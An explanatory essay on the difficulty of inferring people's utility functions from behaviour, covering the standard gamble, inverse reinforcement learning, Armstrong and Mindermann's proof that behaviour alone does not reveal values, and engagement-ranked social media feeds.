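# Why it is hard to model a person's utility function from behaviour

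## What a utility function is and what behaviour can show of it

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a higher number means the person wants that outcome more. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy and to judge whether a policy leaves them better off, and health services use them to compare treatments. Nobody can directly observe how much a person wants an outcome, so researchers have to infer the utility function from what the person does or says.

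Builders of AI systems have taken up the same problem because they often cannot write down what they want a system to achieve. In chess, they can score a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Nobody has a comparable formula for how well an egg is scrambled, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on training robots. *The Nature of Preferences* (Lambert) introduces the training of chatbots on human judgements with another example that lacks a formula, choosing the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A model of what people want could replace the missing formula, and an assistant that serves one user needs a model of that user.

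### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a comparison between two outcomes, such as wanting A more than B. A utility function can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of outcomes if those preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that someone who prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries also prefers cherries to strawberries. The outcomes then fall into a single ranking, and any numbers that rise along the ranking form an ordinal utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same preferences.

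An ordinal utility function cannot help with a risky choice, because it does not show whether the best outcome is worth gambling for. Risky choices require a cardinal utility function, which also shows the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes. The classic way to measure those gaps is the standard gamble.

### The standard gamble

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The traveller can have Bangkok for certain, or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. The traveller prefers the lottery when p is 1, prefers Bangkok when p is 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 3/4, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, the lottery's expected utility (the sum of each city's utility times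 its probability) is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up the scale. For the same reason, the numbers can't be compared between people. Two travellers may give identical answers even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

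In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved under what conditions a person's preferences over lotteries fit such a function. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must also satisfy continuity and independence. Continuity means that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, the person finds some lottery over those two exactly as good as the middle outcome. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change which one the person prefers.

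Many people violate independence. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in dollars. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If the utility of $0 is 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities satisfy both. A standard gamble will still produce a figure for such a person, even though no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function fits their preferences.

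People may also misjudge the probabilities. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10 for certain and a 60% chance of $20. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $20 has a utility of 1, the standard gamble puts the utility of $10 at 0.6. But if this person treats a 60% chance as though it were 50%, the right figure is 0.5, and the difference of 0.1 comes from how they treat probabilities rather than how they value money. Van Osch and Stiggelbout (2008) list this distortion among the known biases of the standard gamble, which they also call the gold standard for measuring utility in health.

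Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) used the method in a British study, *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*. They asked 302 adults from the general public to imagine having seizures caused by a brain tumour. Respondents chose between ten years in that state, followed by death, and a gamble with some chance of ten years in perfect health and otherwise a painless death within a week. They saw eleven such choices in a list, with the gamble's chance of death falling from 100% to 0% in steps of ten points. The point where they switched from one option to the other gave their utility for the state on a scale from death (0) to perfect health (1).

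For the mildest of these conditions, one seizure a year without loss of awareness, the mean was 0.504 and the standard deviation 0.361. Answers scattered evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the mean is a poor guide to any one respondent. The researchers could average the answers only because they gave death and perfect health the same two values for everyone. More than half of respondents (56%) called the task difficult or a little difficult. The software stopped them from switching back and forth within a list, so one possible sign of confusion could not appear.

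Such a wide spread could come from real disagreement or from guesswork. Reliability is the share of variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people rather than random error. At a reliability of 0.6, for instance, 40% of the variance in the seizure answers would be noise. To estimate reliability, the researcher has to question the same people more than once.

### Watching and asking

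The seizure study collected stated preferences, the ones people report when asked, and nobody in it risked death. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer choice on choices alone. Suppose a shopper who once picks x when y is available never picks y without also picking x from any selection that contains both. If all the shopper's choices are consistent in this way, an economist can construct a complete and transitive ranking from them without assuming anything about the shopper's mind.

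*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on the philosophy of economics, raises two objections to the idea that such a ranking is all there is to preference. The first is that people have preferences about matters on which they never get a choice, so a record of their choices can't show those preferences. Defining preference as what the person *would* choose doesn't solve this, because a hypothetical choice is no easier to observe than a preference. The second objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as wants. Romeo takes poison in the tomb when he could have eloped with Juliet, because he believes she is dead. An observer who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with her.

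Asking people what they prefer avoids the first problem and sometimes the second, but there is disagreement about what their answers are evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes two views. An answer may be a report from someone with privileged access to their own mind, or it may be one more piece of behaviour, like choosing an orange.

### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

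Computer scientists usually work with a reward function. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, this function assigns a number r(s, a) to each situation s and action a. The agent tries to maximise the sum r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The economist's utility corresponds to the whole sum, and reward to what each step contributes.

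Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the inference needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how actions relate to rewards. Most methods assume that the person acts optimally or nearly so. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a research project on the data such methods need, gives the example of someone who takes the long way home because they do not know about a shortcut. A program that assumes they know every route will wrongly infer that something along the longer one attracts them. Separately, it has been proved that even a complete record of behaviour is compatible with many different reward functions.

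The method can still be useful on a large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24% on a measure of overall quality.

### Choices with noise in them

People do not always choose the same way twice, so most models of choice include an element of chance. For choices between two options, a standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

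P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If a person's utility is 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, the chance that they choose tea is 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 between the utilities would raise the chance to 88%, and a gap of 0 would make it 50%. The formula also works in reverse. Someone who takes tea 73 times in 100 has a gap of about 1. Ordinary choices can therefore yield cardinal utilities without lotteries, but only because the amount of noise serves as the unit.

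Economists derive the formula by supposing that on each occasion a random amount adds to the utility of each option, and that the person takes the option with the larger total. If the random amounts are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, the formula follows exactly. Using it therefore means making three assumptions about the noise. The first is that its typical size is the same for every pair of options, whether they are two teas or two careers. The second is that it is independent from one occasion to the next, which rules out people remembering an earlier answer and repeating it. The third is that it does not favour either option, so if a person tends to pick whatever is listed first, the estimated utilities will include the effect of that habit.

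Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the 27 cups of coffee. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' reading, in which the person responds to circumstances the observer cannot see, so coffee was the better choice on those days. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats the noise as the person's inability to pick the best option reliably, which makes the coffee a mistake. Its version of the rule multiplies every utility by a number, β, that represents how consistently the person chooses. A person with β = 2 and a utility gap of 1 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and a gap of 2, so a consistent person with weak preferences looks the same as an erratic one with strong preferences.

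### Counting the questions

Even if a person's answers contain no noise, ranking ten outcomes takes at least 22 pairwise comparisons. Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 possible rankings, each comparison can at best halve the number remaining, and 21 halvings can distinguish only 2,097,152. The resulting ranking is only ordinal, so it shows the order of the person's preferences but not their strength. Noisy answers require many more comparisons. At a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.5, a person picks their preferred option 62% of the time, and an observer who goes by the majority needs about forty independent repeats of that one question to have a 95% chance of identifying the preferred option.

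Most outcomes that matter to people are combinations of features. If a job is described by twenty yes/no features, such as whether it has a pension or involves night shifts, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible jobs. By the same halving argument, a full ranking of them takes more than 19 million comparisons. A person making one comparison every ten seconds, without sleep, would need about six years.

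Modellers avoid having to estimate a million separate values by assuming that features simply add up, so that a pension is worth the same whatever else the job offers. They then need only twenty weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the independence assumptions behind such sums strong, and plenty of people would violate them by, for example, minding night shifts only if the commute were long. Allowing an interaction between every pair of features adds 20 × 19/2 = 190 numbers, for a total of 210, and interactions among triples would add another 1,140. By comparison, Robinson and colleagues put eleven standard gambles to each respondent, not counting one for practice, and had already cut the number of health states to spare people effort.

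### Four obstacles

Scarce data is only one of the difficulties, and it helps to consider them separately because solving one may not help with another.

An observer can see what people do and hear what they say, but cannot directly observe what they value, and people sometimes keep what they want to themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl, though she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her host sees a refusal, and may well get a polite answer if he asks. He would learn nothing more by repeating the dinner with one apple in the bowl, however many times he did so.

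Preferences also vary, both between people, as the seizure answers suggest, and within one person, who may want coffee at breakfast and beer after mowing the lawn. A modeller can restore consistency by writing the context into the outcome ("beer on a hot afternoon"), but this creates many more outcomes to value. Change over time is harder to model. Lambert points out that preferences drift, possibly even while a person works through a long series of comparisons. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering that thrillers are the favourite. The early choices are poor evidence of what the viewer likes because the viewer is still finding out.

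Many values, such as safety and freedom, are abstract and remote from any single choice. *Data for IRL* contrasts a discussion of nuclear disarmament with one about Covid-19 measures. Safety matters in both but takes different forms, while freedom comes up only in the second. Someone who had heard only the first discussion could not predict what a speaker would say in the second. Some abstract comparisons may have no answer at all. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, in which case completeness fails and utility numbers cannot represent the comparison.

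Finally, there is little data on each person. The Google Maps model used 110 million trips, but any single driver supplied only a tiny fraction of them. Many of the most revealing choices, such as whom to marry, come only once or twice in a life. Others never come, so a modeller must guess at the values they would have revealed. Modellers usually fill these gaps with data from other people. This works well for values that nearly everyone shares, such as the objection to hurting others needlessly, but badly for values peculiar to the person, which a model of one individual also has to get right.

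## A proof that complete knowledge of behaviour does not reveal values

An observer who assumes nothing about how rational a person is cannot work out what that person wants, even if the observer can predict exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They also argued that the usual scientific remedy, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, does not help.

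The result bears most directly on ambitious value learning, the proposal to learn from human behaviour a utility function that captures what people care about, and then to have an AI system maximise it. Imitating people requires knowing what they do, but doing better than them also requires knowing which of their actions are mistakes.

### Policies, planners and rewards

A policy π is a complete description of a person's behaviour. For each situation s, it gives the action π(s) that the person would take. Nora, for example, eats a slice of cake every evening, so her policy gives "eat cake" for each evening. It also covers what she would say if someone asked her about cake, since answering is an action too.

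A planner p turns a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, into a policy p(R). The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A fully rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward over time, while a short-sighted one returns the policy that earns the most immediate reward. The observer knows the person's policy π and wants to recover p and R. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

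Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore does not rule out any reward function.

No real person has a planner like that, but more believable planners also fit Nora. She may love cake and be choosing well, or she may care more about her health and give in every evening. Both accounts predict that she will eat cake tonight, and they can also predict the same answers from her to any question about it.

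The same gap appears if the observer reasons with probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, the observer has to calculate

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

which adds up over all planners how likely each one is and how likely it makes the behaviour. Without P(p), an opinion about which planners are plausible before seeing any data, the sum has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless one adds a further premise.

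### Three explanations that fit everyone

Some compatible pairs are so general that they fit any person at all. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward function | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and eats cake anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
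| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function turns the greedy pair into the anti-greedy one, and the same method works on any pair. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Every explanation of a person's behaviour therefore has a counterpart that fits equally well, in which the person wants the opposite and fails to get it to the same degree that they succeed in the first explanation.

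Acting cautiously does little to help an assistant that cannot tell these explanations apart. The regret of a policy is the best total reward available minus the reward the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

A dessert order shows where the half comes from. Suppose cake is worth 1 to Nora and no cake −1, or the other way round, and the assistant doesn't know which. If it orders cake and she doesn't want any, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, the expected value is 0, so the expected regret is 1 whichever she prefers. Any other odds would raise the expected regret for one of the two preferences, so the assistant cannot guarantee an expected regret below half the maximum.

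### Why simplicity does not help

Any set of data fits countless absurd theories, and scientists normally discard those by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy with a very short program that applies the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
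2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a very short program. For the greedy pair, the reward function only has to check whether an action is the one that the policy prescribes.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

An observer who prefers simple explanations could therefore conclude that Nora wants nothing. Simplicity also can't distinguish an explanation from its mirror image, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program. Even an observer who found the right account of Nora would have another that is about as simple, in which she wants the opposite.

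Part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that the account people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They support it by pointing out how much such an account has to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to give the size of each such bias. People also disagree about which choices are biased. When Slovic and Tversky asked about Allais's lotteries in 1974, participants differed over what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove the conjecture because that would require a formal definition of a reasonable account, and anyone who had one could probably solve the original problem. The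 mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If a language used the single character "0" to stand for the true account of Nora, the true account would be the simplest in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. How to define "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. This leaves a gap in the argument, but it's hard to see how an observer could exploit it, because the designer of the language would have to build in a theory of human psychology to make the true account short, and simplicity was supposed to replace that kind of assumption.

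Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising slow programs still leaves the indifferent planner among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

### The smoker

Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, give a more realistic example. Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if a treatment could guarantee that quitting would succeed. He may value smoking, or he may not value it and smoke because he is addicted, denies the health risks or believes he would start again regardless. An assistant should perhaps offer him cigarettes if he values smoking, but certainly not if he doesn't.

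The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, so adding more situations does not refute it. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would fail to find his values even with data from infinitely many random scenarios. People who think Bob is addicted rely on their general knowledge of addiction, which Steinhardt and Evans doubt anyone can easily write down as formal assumptions.

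### Milder kinds of ambiguity

If the observer can assume that the person always chooses optimally, much less remains uncertain. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the remaining uncertainty into two kinds.

Representational ambiguity arises because the scale of utility is arbitrary, as it is in the standard gamble, and because no experiment can rule out that the person is indifferent to everything.

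Experimental ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too few environments. If Nora has only ever chosen between cake and fruit, nobody can tell from her choices where ice cream would rank, but an experimenter can offer her ice cream. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them to recover everything about the agent's utility function except its scale. But this works only if the agent is optimal. If Nora's rationality is unknown, the indifferent planner will fit her behaviour in the new environments too.

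Near-rational agents fall in between. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, as in the Bradley–Terry model, but also looks ahead to later rewards. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that complete data on such an agent determine its rewards except for "potential shaping", which moves reward between steps without changing how the actions in any one situation compare. Suppose Nora buys her cake in the afternoon and eats it in the evening, and γ is the weight she gives to a reward one step away. She might value buying at 0 and eating at 1, or buying at γ and eating at 0. Going to the shop is worth γ to her in both cases, so she goes equally often.

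The difference matters only if circumstances change. If somebody else were going to eat the cakes, Nora would keep buying them only if she enjoyed the buying. Rawat and Rust report a proof that two environments with sufficiently different consequences are enough to identify a near-rational agent's rewards up to a constant.

### People who discount the future unevenly

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that knowing a person's bias exactly does not remove the problem for one of the best-documented biases. The usual weight for a reward t steps away is γᵗ, which falls by the same proportion with each step. Behavioural studies suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. This weight falls steeply at first and then levels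 off, so preferences can reverse as time passes.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the reversal with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits of exercising have a reward of 30, each one step later than the last. With k = 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. A "naive" person joins and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and never joins. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three have the same rewards, and Skalse and Abate leave open which type fits people best.

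They then assume that the observer knows the type, the discount function and the amount of noise, and has unlimited data. Even so, in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps, for each reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under ordinary exponential discounting. The only exception is when the person's discount over the first step equals γ.

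Suppose Nora can have fruit now, worth 0.7 to her, or order a cake that arrives tomorrow. She might value eating the cake at 1 and ordering it at 0, or ordering it at 0.5 and eating it at 0. With k = 1, tomorrow's rewards count half, so ordering is worth 0.5 to her in both cases and she chooses fruit equally often. An assistant that corrects for her impatience by giving tomorrow's rewards a weight of 0.9 should order the cake in the first case (0.9 against 0.7) and give her fruit in the second (0.7 against 0.5), but it cannot tell from her choices which case it is in.

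People who are still finding out what they like pose a similar problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an observer assumes only that a learner's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn at most which action is best. If the observer assumes instead that the learner is settling into a Boltzmann pattern, the observer can also work out from the same choices how strongly the learner prefers each action to the others.

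### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann propose addressing this problem by adding normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that nobody can derive from observation. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

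One possible source of such assumptions is the process behind a choice. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could observe her reasoning could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence. But they would still have to know which brain activity represents "cards", and working that out requires further assumptions.

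Another candidate is to trust the choices people make after reflection. Steinhardt and Evans describe the idea that people who think for a long time, consult experts or try out the options first tend to choose more in line with their true values. For Nora, this would mean giving more weight to the meals she plans at leisure than to what she does at nine in the evening. The assumption is plausible, but the data don't prove it. Someone could accept all the same data and believe that Nora's evening choices show what she really wants, while her plans only reflect what she thinks she ought to want.

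### Learning biases where the wants are known

An observer could try to measure a person's biases, rather than assume them, on tasks where the person's aims are clear, and then use the results on other tasks. Rohin Shah and three colleagues tested this in 2019 on simulated people with known biases. They trained a neural network to model how these people planned while also learning their rewards.

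Without further assumptions, the method failed, much as the theorem suggests it would. The planner and the rewards together reproduced the behaviour, but an agent that pursued the learned rewards earned about zero on average, no better than if it had pursued random rewards. The researchers then tried two remedies. In one, they revealed the true rewards for about half of the tasks, trained the planner on those tasks, froze it, and inferred the rewards for the rest. In the other, they revealed no rewards but first trained the planner to act optimally, so that it would start close to rationality and move away only as far as the behaviour required. Shah said the second remedy worked "reasonably well". *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the approach less favourably, saying that it met significant practical challenges.

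Both remedies require the planner to be the same across tasks. Shah conceded that this is hard to define, since a planner that behaves one way on Mondays and another on Tuesdays is still technically a single planner. In practice, the researchers relied on neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns. This tendency can help here because the known rewards, or the starting point near rationality, have already ruled out the degenerate pairs.

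The remedy with known rewards also needs tasks where what people want is beyond dispute. Rawat and Rust mention an example from sport, a study of professional tennis players that assumed each server wanted to win the game and used this to infer what the servers believed about their chances with different serves. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of the prize and so should be worth twice as much as one. But this holds only for people who maximise expected utility, and Allais's examples show that many people do not. Even a perfect account of someone's errors in tennis may not describe their errors in choices about cake or cigarettes.

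### The restrictions economists impose

Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Their models describe people who make a series of choices from a limited set of options and look ahead while doing so. Rawat and Rust set out the restrictions that let economists recover rewards from such choices:

- The person maximises expected discounted reward, apart from random shocks of a known form.
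- The person's beliefs match the true odds ("rational expectations").
- The economist knows the discount factor.
- In every situation, the economist knows the reward of one "anchor" action.

The anchor is needed because there are fewer equations than unknowns. With 100 situations and two options in each, there are 200 unknown rewards, but behaviour supplies only 100 independent numbers, one choice probability for each situation. The anchor fixes one reward per situation, which leaves 100 unknowns and a unique solution.

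Sometimes an anchor is easy to defend. In a 2026 study of people who read fiction in instalments, Lee and colleagues set the reward of giving up on a story at zero. However, a wrong anchor cannot be detected from the data. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward equal to the logarithm of the choice probability fits any behaviour perfectly. If Nora ate cake on only 90% of evenings, the reward would be log 0.9 = −0.11 for cake and log 0.1 = −2.30 for no cake. The gap of 2.20 implies a 90% chance of eating cake, which matches her behaviour exactly. These rewards describe a person for whom the future makes no difference, and are in effect a noisy version of the greedy degenerate pair.

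These restrictions have still been useful. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners, estimated when Denmark had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Economists used the model to calculate that lowering this tax and raising the one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and reduce emissions. Some predictions of this kind depend on the choice of anchor, but others do not. However, the model assumes that people choose what is best for them given what they know, so an economist who applied it to Bob would have to conclude that he values smoking.

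### Testing instead of watching

An observer who can experiment might do better than one who only watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility for a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, such as restaurants, and learns from the results. Some users misperceive the results, and the observer sees only the user's choices.

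Passive observation cannot reveal a fixed misperception. Suppose a restaurant pleases a user 40% of the time, and the user remembers every good meal correctly but recalls half of the bad ones as good. The remembered success rate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's pattern of choices is identical to that of an accurate user whom the restaurant pleases 70% of the time, however long the observer watches. The classifiers they trained to tell such users apart were right 50% of the time.

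The observer can then intervene by making an option fail several times in a row. An accurate user soon gives up on it, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against an existing belief, keeps going back. In simulations, the observer could distinguish the two types well within 16 rounds if it also forced the user to keep choosing the failing option, and within 27 if it let the user choose freely and interfered only with the results. The test can fail to detect fixed misperceptions. For example, a forced failure looks the same to an accurate user as to one who sometimes overlooks successes but never mistakes a failure for a success.

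The theorem applies to these experiments too. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including rigged ones, and so already knows how every such test would turn out. Biechy and colleagues can interpret their results because they specify two candidate planners in advance, along with the user's initial beliefs and rule for choosing. They also acknowledge that they have not tested the method on people, that 16 failures in a row would drive most users away, and that an assistant should never fabricate outcomes. Even a successful test would show only that a user misjudges evidence, and the assistant would still have to work out what the user wants.

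### Where this leaves practical methods

The theorem does not directly refute any working method, because all of them make assumptions. It also places no limit on prediction, since even the degenerate pairs predict behaviour perfectly. In a 2008 study that Rawat and Rust cite, inverse reinforcement learning correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on held-back trips. Almost everyone agrees that taxi drivers want to arrive soon and cheaply, and that a missed turning is a mistake. The danger is greater where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they might over Nora and Bob, because the method's assumptions then determine the answer.

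A wrong assumption can also produce false confidence. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who had nine days to finish a tedious paper and put it off until the last day. Because delay brings a small penalty, a perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. After six days, a program that assumed rationality with some random noise assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. When the person finished it, the program treated all of this behaviour as noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

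Checking predictions may not expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong can easily be less accurate, so a programmer who selects for accuracy will keep the wrong model. The programmer will discover the mistake only if a shortcut to the goal appears and the person takes it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to predictions that depend closely on the person's goals, but choosing those predictions already requires some idea of what the goals are.

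Researchers don't yet know how accurate a model of human error needs to be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and a more accurate one reduced them. This is encouraging if the relevant biases can be measured. But Chan and colleagues could tell that the errors had shrunk only because they knew the true rewards, which nobody knows for a real person.

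## Social media feeds that infer preferences from clicks

Social media companies have more data on individual behaviour than almost anyone else who tries to infer what people want. They record what each user clicks on, replies to, shares and lingers over. Yet when researchers ask users whether they are glad to have seen the posts in their feeds, their answers often don't match their clicks, which suggests that a shortage of data is not the main obstacle.

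### How a feed scores posts

Most feeds rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will share a post or how long they will spend on it. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that platforms also use other signals because engagement may not match what people value.

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code for its "For You" feed. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the 2026 version, explains the scoring. The program gathers a few thousand candidate posts and predicts about sixty possible user reactions to each. It multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score the post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a report −234, and each second of viewing 0.004.

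Suppose the program is comparing two posts for a user called Omar. One is a friend's holiday photo, with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and ten seconds of expected viewing. Its score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.14. The other is a politician's insult, with a 2% chance of a like, a 5% chance of a reply and twenty seconds of expected viewing. Its score is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.08 = 0.34, so the program ranks it above the photo. A 0.1% chance that Omar would report the insult would subtract 0.234 from its score and put it below the photo.

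X's engineers may not think a reply is worth ten likes, since according to comments in the code, the larger weights partly make up for how rare some reactions are. But the ranking serves Omar well only if his reactions are good evidence of what he wants to see, and people also reply to posts that annoy them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) mentions a field experiment in which some people clicked on links because they were having trouble finding what they were looking for, so a system that maximised clicks would have made it harder for them to find it.

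### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a social media user as having two systems: an impulsive System 1, which reacts only to the post in front of it, and a reflective System 2, which looks ahead. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away.

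After each post, system 1 wants another with probability p, in which case the user scrolls on automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each post while it is still interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. Each post also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W.

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each of these is worth v − W. System 1 then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, which give system 2 nothing and cost W each. So for one visit:

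expected number of posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, system 2 does not open the app at all. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, the posts become more compulsive as p rises, with these results:

| p | Posts per visit | Utility of the visit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
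| 0.9 | 0 (it would be 19) | 0 (it would be −4) |

Engineers who saw only how long visits lasted would think they were improving the feed until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who delete their accounts after heavy use.

Longer visits can also mean that the user is better off. If the engineers left p at 0 and made the posts interesting for longer, by raising q to 0.929, visits would also lengthen from 10 posts to 14, but the user's utility would rise from 5 to 7. We therefore can't tell from the length of a 14-post visit whether it was worth 7 to the user or only 1.

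Compulsive posts may also be more enjoyable, so a feed that shows some of them may be better for the user than one that avoids them all. Suppose enjoyment rises with compulsiveness, with v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The best p for the user is then 0.5, which gives 11 posts and a utility of 6. Visits are longest when p is about 0.9, which gives nearly 19 posts and a utility of 0.

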